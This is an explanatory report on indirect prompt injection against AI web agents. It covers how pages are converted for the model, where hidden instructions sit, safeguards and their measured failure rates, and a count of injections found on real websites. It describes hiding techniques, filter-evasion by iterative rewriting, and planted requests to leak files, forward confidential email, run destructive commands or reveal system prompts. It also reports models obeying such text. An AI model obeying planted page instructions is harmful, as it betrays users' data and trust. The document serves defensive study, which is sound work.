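# Limits of safeguards against malicious page content in AI web agents

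## How a web agent reads a page, and how hidden text can steer it

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. It can look up a price, fill in a form, book a table or pay a bill. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, makes each decision. Some agents work inside a browser, while others, known as computer-use agents, control a whole computer through its mouse and keyboard.

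The pages an agent reads come mostly from strangers, any of whom can plant instructions in the text, hoping the model will follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Often the user cannot see the planted text. Developers have added several kinds of safeguards, from filters that scan the page to requests for the user's approval before a purchase. These have made known attacks much less likely to work, but they don't stop every attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in November 2025 that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection."

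### One task, step by step

Suppose a resident asks an agent to find out what the council charges for bin collection and then sign up for it. The agent works in a cycle, which *GapLeak* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in web agents, divides into observing, planning and acting. The software around the model opens the council's site in a browser, captures the current state of the page, and passes it to the model with the resident's request. The model picks one next action, such as clicking the link about bins. The software carries out the click through an automation tool like Playwright, which controls the browser with code. A new page loads and the cycle repeats until the agent has found the price and sent the form.

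Web agents differ in what they give the model at each step. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes one text-based design. The model gets the user's instruction, the last action with any error message, the page's address, and a list of the visible elements it can act on, each with a short identifier such as "a51". It must name an identifier when it acts, so it cannot click on anything that is not in the list. The design caps the input at 26,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When a session would exceed the cap, the software replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts.

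So the model works only from a capture of the page. If the capture contains a sentence the resident cannot see on the screen, the model reads that sentence along with the collection days.

### Four views of one page

Agents receive pages in four main forms. The most complete is HTML, the code that a site sends to the browser, including styling rules, programmers' comments and descriptive data for search engines. HTML is bulky. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single field for entering a weight takes up more than 100 lines.

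Extracted text is what remains after software strips out the HTML tags, sometimes with headings and links kept in a simple notation called Markdown. The accessibility tree is an outline that browsers build for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. It lists every heading, link and button with a role and a label, and the weight field shrinks to a few lines. OpenAI's *Publishers and developers FAQ* describes how ChatGPT Atlas, a browser the company has since retired, used those same labels to interpret pages. A screenshot is a picture of the page as the browser draws it.

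Many agents combine two of these views because each has gaps. An accessibility tree may not show that a dialog box covers the rest of the page, so an agent that relies on it may try to click what lies underneath. The view also affects what information reaches the model and when. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Agent Are You?* that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it captures a button, while one working from HTML or the accessibility tree may have the button in its input from the start. They note that HTML can likewise expose text that people never see.

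Extractors also differ from one another. MDN's *Node* page, part of a standard reference for web developers, contrasts two commands that pull text out of a page. The textContent command returns the text of every element, whatever its styling, and leaves out comments. The innerText command takes styling into account and skips hidden elements, but it makes the browser recalculate the layout, which takes time. A developer who picks the faster command lets invisible text through to the model, perhaps without thinking about it.

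Screenshots come closest to what a person sees, but they don't match it exactly. *When Agents See Differently* (2026), a study of agents on phones, notes that a screenshot's pixels retain text too faint for a person to notice, and that a screenshot can include content that the camera cutout covers on the phone's display.

### Six planted instructions

A small test from autumn 2026 shows how much depends on the view of the page an agent receives. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections that listed a £52 annual subscription and collections on Tuesdays or Thursdays. Saxton planted six instructions in the page, five hidden and one a visible note to AI assistants, then asked a home-built system of AI agents about the bins. Together, the instructions called for the agent to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration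 files to an outside address, start another agent, and report that the subscription was free.

The system's text extractor ignores styling. It dropped two of the six, the comment and the image description, and passed the other four to the model as ordinary page text. The table compares that result with what the other views would contain. The columns for those views follow from how browsers work, as described in two guides for web designers, University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques* and Indiana University's *Hidden content and web page accessibility*. The guides explain which methods remove text from the screen and which remove it from the accessibility tree.

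| Where the instruction sat | HTML | Text extractor (Saxton's result) | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | present | dropped | absent | absent |
| Block that the styling switches off (display:none) | present | present | absent | absent |
| White text on white | present | present | present | absent |
| Description of an image (alt text) | present | dropped | present | absent |
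| One-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers | present | present | absent | too small to read |
| Visible note to AI assistants | present | present | present | present |

Switching from one view of the page to another can therefore remove some hidden content while adding other hidden content. The accessibility tree would have left out the switched-off block and included the image description, while the extractor did the reverse. Only the screenshot would have left out all five hidden instructions, and it would still have included the visible one.

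Conversion can also lose an injection by accident, which makes tests hard to compare. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages for *BrowseSafe++*, with an injection in one page of each pair. They wanted every injection to appear in all four views. When one was missing from a view, they moved it elsewhere on the page and rendered the page again. They discarded pairs that still failed after three attempts.

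Saxton asked the question from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. All three gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. A check afterwards found no new file, task, email or agent. The test covered one page, one person's system and one fixed wording, and Saxton concludes only that a refusal the model chooses is "a behaviour, not a control".

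Older and smaller models did worse with similar material. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) gave two models the HTML and visible text of 140 pages containing planted instructions and asked for summaries. The planted text influenced Llama 4 Scout on 41 pages and the smaller Gemma 9B on 22, mostly when it was in page metadata, comments or fully transparent text.

The format in which a model receives a page may affect how often it follows an injected instruction that reaches it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) took 100 different injections from real websites and had 13 models summarise each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% on the raw server response. The paper attributes the difference to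 markup, which carries clues that a passage is hidden, whereas text extraction turns the passage into ordinary prose. That explanation seems right but incomplete. About a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones ended in errors because the page was too long for the model. The model could not follow an injection in those runs, which makes the longer formats look safer than they are.

Giving an agent a screenshot along with the page's text may make little difference to how often attacks succeed. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the accessibility tree alone and 11 of 105 with a screenshot added. The test was too small to show whether the screenshot matters.

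A safeguard that deletes everything a person cannot see would also delete text that honest sites routinely hide and that an agent may need to navigate them. Menus stay hidden until someone opens them, and WebAIM's *Invisible Content Just for Screen Reader Users*, a guide from an accessibility group, explains when designers should supply text for blind users that sighted users do not need.

A person and a model can also see different things because the site sends them different pages. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited thousands of popular sites twice at nearly the same moment, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher. The self-declared fetcher got the same page on 74% of sites, an altered one on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Most of the alterations were not specific to AI, since a bot with an unfamiliar name also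 got an altered page on 2.9% of sites. They could still mislead users, because models that answered from a shortened or substituted page often gave materially different information. After checking by hand, the researchers found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text withheld from browsers, including a news publisher that inserted a bank's sponsored copy.

### What an attacker may want

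An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in content an agent reads, meant to divert the agent from the user's request. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the injected instruction in one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Such instructions are rare, but Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 pages in a crawl of 1.2 billion.

The mildest attacks aim for a false answer, such as telling the resident that the subscription is free or recommending the product whose seller planted the text. Others try to make the agent act. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Attackers may also want the agent to leak data. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*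 (Mascellino, 2026) covers a demonstration in which the security firm LayerX got several AI browsers to give up login details. Anthropic gives a more everyday example in which a user asks for draft replies to meeting requests, and white text in one email tells the agent to first forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outsider.

Some site owners plant instructions to keep scrapers off their content or to detect bots in a sign-up form. Planted instructions work the same way whoever wrote them, and an agent doing a legitimate task can also encounter those meant for scrapers and bots.

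### The safeguards, in the order they act

In the example of the resident and the bins, a content filter can scan the council page when it arrives, before the agent does anything. The filter is a classifier, a model trained to sort pages into suspicious and harmless. If it flags the page, the product may block it or warn the agent's model. Anthropic uses classifiers to scan all untrusted content that enters its browser agent's input.

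If the text gets through, the next protection is model-level defence, which means training or prompting the model to disregard injected instructions. Anthropic trains its model on simulated web pages that contain injections, and rewards it for recognising them and declining to comply.

If the model is tricked into proposing to send an email, an action check examines the proposed action and can block it, regardless of the model's reasoning. Saxton's version is a small program that runs before every action. Once an agent has read a web page, the program blocks any action that writes, sends or runs something until the session ends.

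With a confirmation prompt, the agent asks the resident for approval before submitting their card details. This helps only if the resident reads the request and can tell from it that something is wrong.

The last safeguard is the permission model, the rules that fix which sites, data and actions an agent may use and when it must ask. These rules are written before the task begins, but they matter most when the other safeguards have failed, because an agent that cannot send email cannot leak anything that way. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes one such rule in Claude's chat product, under which the tool that fetches pages opens only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. Willison admires the design, but wrote about it because another researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a flaw in it.

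### How to read the numbers

Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes as an attack success rate, which can be measured in two ways. The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and ten attempts succeed in total, the per-attempt rate is 1%. The per-scenario rate is 10% if all ten successes fall in one scenario, and 100% if each falls in a different one.

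Published figures differ in this way. Anthropic's November 2025 test gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counted each attack separately. Against Claude Opus 4.5 with the company's newer safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues allowed up to 64 attempts per task and counted the task as lost if any attempt worked. Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven agents they tested, lost 30.66% of tasks. Because the two tests counted success differently, these results don't show which model is safer.

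The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages or actions that a safeguard wrongly flags. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that scored best at spotting injections in *BrowseSafe++*, flagged about 14% of harmless pages. At that rate, an agent that opens twenty harmless pages for one errand would encounter almost three false alarms on average.

The chance that at least one injection succeeds grows with use. Count an exposure each time an agent opens a page that carries an injection. If each exposure succeeds with probability p, and exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.1% per exposure, 1,000 exposures give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Pages that carry an injection are a small minority of the pages an agent opens.

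The 63% is a rough guide to scale, not a forecast, because real exposures are not independent. Attackers copy one another, and Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of the injections they collected to 54 templates. A template that fails against a model once will probably fail the next hundred times. In the extreme case, where one template in a thousand always works, the others never do, and a user only ever meets one template, that user's risk stays at 0.1% however many pages the agent reads. Successful attacks would instead come in clusters, since a template that works on one user's agent will work on everybody's.

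Agents also share weaknesses. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.73%), although the attacker tuned its text to each agent separately. If the weaknesses were unrelated, the expected share would be about 12%, the product of the seven success rates. On nine in ten of the tasks where attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, they also succeeded against all six other agents.

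The formula assumes that p is fixed, so it can underestimate the risk from an attacker who rewrites the text after each refusal to raise p. In *BrowseSafe++*, the unrevised injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. After revision, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

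## Why instructions and data are hard to separate

A web agent would be much safer if its model took commands only from the user and treated everything on a page as data. Current language models don't guarantee this. They receive all their text through one channel, and an agent often has to follow instructions on the page to complete a task.

### One stream of tokens

When the resident asks about bin collections, the agent's software joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the resident's request and the text of the council page into one sequence of tokens, which it passes to the model. Labels usually show where each part begins, but the labels are tokens too. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe the input as "boundary-less streams of tokens".

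Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue this formally in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, from a single shared table, so the word "send" gets the same numbers whether the resident typed it or a stranger planted it.

The model then passes these numbers through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every position in the text by adding up contributions from other positions, some weighted more heavily than others. At the position where the model chooses its next action, the sum splits into two parts:

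update = (weighted contributions from trusted text) + (weighted contributions from the page)

If the model gives the page any weight at all, text from the page enters the calculation that picks the action.

The last step asks how reliably anyone could tell, from the model's internal numbers, where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

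½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the numbers for trusted text differ in distribution from those for untrusted text. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible classifier using those numbers would get the source wrong 5% of the time.

Requests and web pages clearly overlap at the level of single words, because the same words appear in both. Deeper in the model, the numbers that represent each word also reflect its position and context. Pant and colleagues assume that these numbers overlap too but don't prove it, which weakens their argument. Their result shows that the design doesn't guarantee separation. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't cover systems built to keep the sources apart, for instance with a rule outside the model that decides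 which actions are allowed.

Recognising the source wouldn't be enough anyway. A model could register correctly that a sentence came from the page and still act on it.

### SQL injection and cross-site scripting

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem of mixing instructions with data back to early payphones, which sent a 2600 Hz tone down the same line as the voices to signal that a caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone, and people used it to get free calls. Phone companies eventually fixed the problem by separating the control signals from the conversation.

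SQL injection is the best-known version of this problem on the web. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose the council's site looks up a street by inserting a visitor's text directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command with a blank in it and the site passes the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats that text only as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

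In cross-site scripting, an attacker posts code on a site, for example in a comment. If the site doesn't make the code harmless before including it in a page, other visitors' browsers run it. Sites protect themselves by cleaning what users submit and confining adverts to isolated frames.

These fixes work because databases and browsers have parsers, programs that apply a fixed grammar to decide what counts as a command. A language model has no equivalent, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. The post suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that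 an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf.

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the defences against cross-site scripting don't carry over to agents either. The injected material is ordinary language or an image, so there is no code to strip out, and nobody can isolate the content from an agent whose job is to read it. The paper adds that a database command means the same thing wherever it runs, but the same click might complete a purchase on one page and post a reply on another. A safeguard therefore has to interpret the page to know what a click will do, and the attacker may have written part of that page.

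### Why an agent cannot ignore every instruction on a page

Telling the model to ignore all instructions on the page would prevent it from buying a bin subscription, because the council's sign-up form consists largely of instructions: enter your postcode, choose a collection day, tick the box to accept the terms. The agent could still report the subscription's price.

Any looser rule requires judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the safeguard must first find the instructions inside the data and then decide which of them to follow. The hard cases are what *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) calls on-topic, where the planted instruction concerns the same subject as the user's task. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, a false line about where to send the money looks much like the rest of the invoice.

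Some attacks contain no suspicious instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the request if the approval is real but not if it was invented, and the email reads the same in both cases.

Two situations can look identical to an agent even after it has checked everything it can. In one, the action is legitimate, and in the other, an attacker has faked the evidence. Since the agent sees the same thing both times, it must act with the same probability, q, in both. It therefore falls for the attack with probability q and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that acts in 20% of such cases blocks 80% of the attacks, but also 80%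 of the legitimate actions.

To tell such cases apart, an agent needs better evidence, such as a verified signature or the user's answer to a question. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish how often indistinguishable pairs arise, which depends on what the agent can verify. Such pairs are probably rare for an agent that looks up bin charges and much more common for one that handles a company's correspondence.

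The same paper tests whether existing filters can make this sort of judgement. It uses 4,200 pairs of emails that differ in one clause. In each pair, one email claims that the email assistant already has authority to reply, and the other makes a neutral request. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a filter for injected instructions, scored the emails. The chance that a randomly chosen authority-claiming email scored higher than a randomly chosen neutral one was 0.43 for one version and 0.59 for the other. Guessing would give 0.5.

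That was a hard test because the filters received only the email, not the user's request. But a filter that scans only the page also lacks that request.

### A threshold and a search

A filter gives each text x a suspicion score s(x) and blocks the text if s(x) ≥ t, where t is a threshold the defender picks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless pages, so the false-positive rate that users will tolerate limits how low t can go.

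With the filter and threshold fixed, the attacker looks for a text that meets two conditions:

- it scores below the threshold, s(x) < t;
- when the agent reads it, the agent does what the attacker wants.

An attacker needs only one text that gets past a filter, so the filter's score on a test collection can mislead. A 99% catch rate is an average over existing texts, and the attacker can write new ones.

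If 1% of an attacker's drafts get past the filter and 40% of those change what the agent does, each draft has a 0.4% chance of working. With 200 independent drafts, the chance that at least one works is 55%.

Text bland enough to pass a filter can steer an agent about as well as text the filter catches. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this on two small open models. Attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and attacks they caught would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the texts that beat filters in its tests looked harmless out of context, and that the filters could not have flagged them without many more false alarms.

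The same reasoning applies when the agent's own model is the safeguard. The model has no explicit score or threshold, but the attacker still searches for text that it will follow. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) makes the general point that if a defence separates instructions from data only with some probability, an attacker can use automated search to find inputs on which it fails.

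None of this shows that there is malicious text that works against a particular agent. How long it would take to find such text has to be measured by experiment, and depends largely on the attacker's access. An attacker who can run the filter on their own computer can try thousands of drafts in private, while one who has to plant text on a live page and wait for an agent to visit learns slowly and may alert the developer with failed attempts.

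### Whether layers multiply protection

Developers often respond by stacking safeguards. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks, and the model behind it would follow 10%. If the two fail independently, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of attacks get past both. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing and 10% get through. For the cases in between, the share that gets through is

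0.01 + 0.09 × φ

where φ is the correlation between the two layers' failures, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. At a φ of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get through, more than five times the figure for independent layers. Layers that happen to cover each other's blind spots have a negative φ and do better than 1%.

Three papers give good reason to expect φ to be above zero. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an input that fools a model will also fool a checker from the same provider. Using a checker from another company may help less than hoped, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different vendors agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

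*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) mapped the mistakes of several injection detectors on the same samples and found them "concentrated but not identical". The detectors missed the most attacks in a category of deliberately tricky hidden text.

Direct measurements of φ are scarce. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) provides some for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its rules. The highest correlation was 0.646, between two detectors that read the same network at different depths. This was only 0.026 above the study's baseline, which suggests that the detectors' similar design explained little of the correlation. The figure also comes from attacking each safeguard separately, while in a real product one text has to get past all of them.

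Even a true 1% success rate is an average over a set of attacks, and an attacker who searches needs only one text that works. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, show how large the difference between the average rate and the searching attacker's rate can be. They combined 13 published defences into 65 arrangements of one to four layers and tested them on a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent with tools for banking, travel, office work and messaging. The table compares two of these arrangements with an undefended agent. The attack figures are shares of attempts.

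| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Attacks tailored to the arrangement that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | – |
| Two layers | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Four layers | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The four-layer agent appeared perfectly secure against fixed attacks largely because it did very little. The researchers traced 30 of its 38 failures on harmless tasks to the layers interfering with one another. In a separate check of two of those layers, one added marker characters to a file's ID number, and the agent could then no longer find the file. The extra layers did not make the agent more secure against tailored attacks.

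The kind of defence seems to matter more than the number of defences. Pairs of text defences let through 7.1% of fixed attacks on average, while pairs that combined a text defence with a limit or check on the agent's actions let through 1.7%. This is consistent with different kinds of safeguard sharing fewer weaknesses.

### Marking the text and training the model

One reply to the single-stream argument is that a model doesn't need a perfect boundary between instructions and data if it can learn to recognise a good one. Three well-known defences take this approach.

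Hines and colleagues at Microsoft developed spotlighting, which means changing how outside text looks and telling the model about the change. The simplest version puts markers at the start and end of the text. Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that every part of the passage is marked as outside text. Encoding converts the passage into a code such as base64, which capable models can read. The team tested these methods on 1,000 documents with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, about half the attacks succeeded without the defence, 3.1% with datamarking and none with encoding. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

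Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers a partial explanation for Google's version, which worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text. If so, the model may not be learning much about where text comes from, and the protection may not extend to attacks that are written differently.

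StruQ changes both the input format and the model. Its software puts the request and the outside data in separate fields, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't insert a genuine divider. Near-copies can still get through, so the model has to learn to ignore them. The developers train the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data field, where the correct answer responds only to the request. On Llama-7B, a small model from 2023, hand-written attacks almost never worked after this training. An automated attack that used the model's internal workings to refine its text still succeeded in 58% of cases, down from 97%.

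Like a parameterised query, this prevents an attacker from inserting a genuine divider. However, the model has only learned a tendency to respect the boundary between instructions and data, whereas a database has to respect it.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ's training shows the model good answers without showing it what to avoid. For each input x that contains an injection, they supply a good answer g, which responds to the user, and a bad answer b, which responds to the injection. Training then minimises

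−log σ( β × [ log(π(g|x) / π₀(g|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The quantity falls as training raises the probability of the good answer relative to that of the bad one. With this training, the strongest attack tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded in 8% of cases, compared with 45% with StruQ.

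OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends the idea to several ranks, with the system prompt above the user and the user above outside data. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher one. This helps less when there is no conflict. A resident who asks an agent to pay for a bin subscription probably hasn't said which account the money should go to, so a false account number on the page doesn't contradict anything the resident said.

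All of these figures come from attacks that the developers chose. Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences again with large budgets, revising their texts after each attempt. Success rates rose from as low as 1% to above 95% against spotlighting, and from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign, a larger successor to SecAlign. Against StruQ, every attack they tried worked. The theory implied that some attacks would remain possible, but it gave no way to predict whether they would succeed 2% or 96% of the time.

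Training a model to disregard instructions can also have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked an email assistant to summarise messages, without giving it permission to send any. The ordinary Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed prior authority, and the version with SecAlign training replied to 88.2%. When asked to report suspicious content in another set of emails, the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of planted instructions and the trained version 54.6%. This is one model, and others may behave differently, but the result suggests that learning to ignore injected commands doesn't teach a model to judge what the user has authorised.

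### Managing the risk like fraud

Another reply is that some attacks will succeed but this may not matter, since banks and shops live with a certain amount of fraud and still do business. David C similarly advises organisations to make prompt injection attacks less likely, limit the damage they can do and watch for signs of them, and not to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is too high. OpenAI has also said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

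The comparison with fraud works for small, reversible losses, such as a mistaken subscription that the council can refund, but not for a confidential email that an agent has forwarded, which nobody can recall. Many losses may also happen at once, because many people's agents share the same weaknesses. To manage the risk this way, a developer needs to test how often attacks succeed and know how much harm a single success can do. The developer can limit that harm in advance by restricting what the agent can do.

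## Hidden instructions found on real websites

The risk to a web agent depends partly on how many pages carry planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed public count of these pages. They found that such pages are rare and that most of their writers seem to have wanted to deter scrapers. Since then, security companies have reported pages with instructions meant to make agents spend money.

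### A phrase search of 1.2 billion pages

The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a detection model on that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for fixed phrases. They collected typical injection wording from research papers, blogs and industry reports, then swapped in synonyms to expand the list to 3,963 phrases.

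The crawl produced 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, because tutorials, news stories and code samples about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped matches that had the same wording and position in the page, then judged whether the text was an instruction to a machine or only discussed one. Each reviewed separate material, and they cross-checked samples of 200. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Those pages belong to 285 hosts, so some sites repeat their text across many pages.

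To find more varied examples, the researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, including ones that no web page links to. That brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. This total can't be used to calculate a rate, because the researchers retrieved only results that matched their search phrases from these services. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) puts the web rate at roughly 13 per million pages, but that figure seems to come from dividing the combined total by the crawl's pages alone.

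Most of the injections are copies. Fifty-four templates cover 95% of the collected injections, and one of them appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all hosts in the collection.

### What the phrases miss

A phrase search finds only the wording its designers thought of, which affects the conclusions as well as the count. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright rather than using subtler persuasion. But many of their search phrases were commands of that kind, so the search would favour such injections anyway.

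The cloaking study by Chen and colleagues found four sites that addressed AI systems in text withheld from browsers. Their phrase list caught only one of these, and they found the other three by reading through the differences between page versions by hand.

The same researchers also found open, more politely worded attempts to steer models. About 17% of the popular domains they examined have an llms.txt file, in which a site describes itself for AI systems. About 70 sites use the file to tell models how to describe the company, which pages to prefer or which products to recommend. The researchers asked six open-weight models 118 questions, with and without the relevant directive in the file. The directive raised the share of answers that followed it by about seven percentage points, and warning the models to treat retrieved text as untrusted barely changed that increase. A search for crude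 override commands would miss most of these directives.

Nakibly and Babo avoided the problem by searching for all hidden text, whatever its wording. They studied GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and where AI agents now sort bug reports and review proposed changes. They first tried a phrase list on one month of posts. After they removed the output of review tools and text by project owners, 116 of the 123 remaining matches were false alarms. They then extracted all the text that GitHub does not display and had language models, and then people, judge its purpose.

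Of 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026, about 4.9 million contained hidden text, and in 2,281 of them it was addressed to an AI system. That is 16 per million, about twice the rate in the web crawl, though GitHub comments and web pages are hardly comparable units. For every item with a hidden message to an AI, more than 2,000 had other hidden text, such as notes to human editors. Invisibility by itself would therefore be a very poor signal of an injection, at least on GitHub, though Khodayari and colleagues suggest it could help detect them.

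Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. It may miss many popular sites too. Chen and colleagues found that about a quarter of popular sites refused a visitor using the name of Common Crawl's crawler, although some of them might admit the real one. The phrase list would miss most injections in other languages and any that appear only in an image. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound.

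### Where the text sits and who puts it there

About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that browsers never display. Most of these (7,887) are in HTTP headers, the short fields that a server sends before the page itself. Another 1,996 are in structured data, mostly descriptions written for search engines. The remaining 675 and 221 are in code comments and in metadata such as page titles, respectively.

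The other 4,608 are in ordinary page elements, though people rarely see them either. When the researchers reopened the pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 of these injections still there but hidden, often because the text matched the background or another element covered it. Only 236 were visible. Another 1,583 were gone, in some cases because a job advert had expired or a form had changed. The pages for the rest would not load.

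None of the four page views described earlier includes headers, so an agent that relies on those views would never receive about half of the injections in this collection. Only software that passes the full server response to its model would expose the model to these injections.

In the crawl, site operators had planted 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. People posting job adverts or listings on other companies' platforms planted 17.6%, and commenters planted 1.8%. Injections placed on someone else's website were therefore a minority, although a site's operator can also be an attacker.

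Site operators also tend to leave the text in place. The Internet Archive held older copies of the crawled pages, and 66% of those from a year earlier already contained an injection. The injection rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the 100,000th, with exceptions such as job boards and shopping sites. An agent that stays on well-known sites should therefore encounter injections on fewer than the average of eight pages in a million.

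### Scraper traps, adverts and theft

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by aim. One injection can have several aims, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Typical request | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's output | Produce random or endless text | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | Do not copy this or train on it | 4,093 | 1,795 |
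| Detect AI bots | Include a telltale word in the reply | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the task and do something else | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | Recommend it, cite it or review it well | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys | 13 | 10 |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive, which makes the web look more hostile than it probably is. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive text and 1,795 had protective text, so at least 1,617 had both. Feeding junk to a scraper is one way to protect a site's content, so much of the disruption is probably defensive.

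Even so, the disruptive group includes 157 injections with commands for the agent to run, some of which would delete files or databases. The people who wrote them may have meant them as a joke or as revenge on scrapers, but a user whose agent ran the commands would still lose the files.

Attempts at manipulation came from fewer hosts. Two hosts accounted for all 542 injections that demanded citations, and 48 injections tried to get a job candidate past an AI screener. Attempts at theft were rarer still. Nine injections tried to extract a system prompt, and four tried to extract secrets. The researchers list no category for payments, which suggests payment scams were rare or absent among the injections they found.

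### How often models followed the instructions

The summarisation trials described earlier consisted of 5,200 runs across 13 models and four page formats. Khodayari and colleagues reviewed every result by hand and found that the models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

The three smallest models accounted for 50 of those 81 cases. They followed 8% of the injections when given the page as plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed injections in five of 800 runs.

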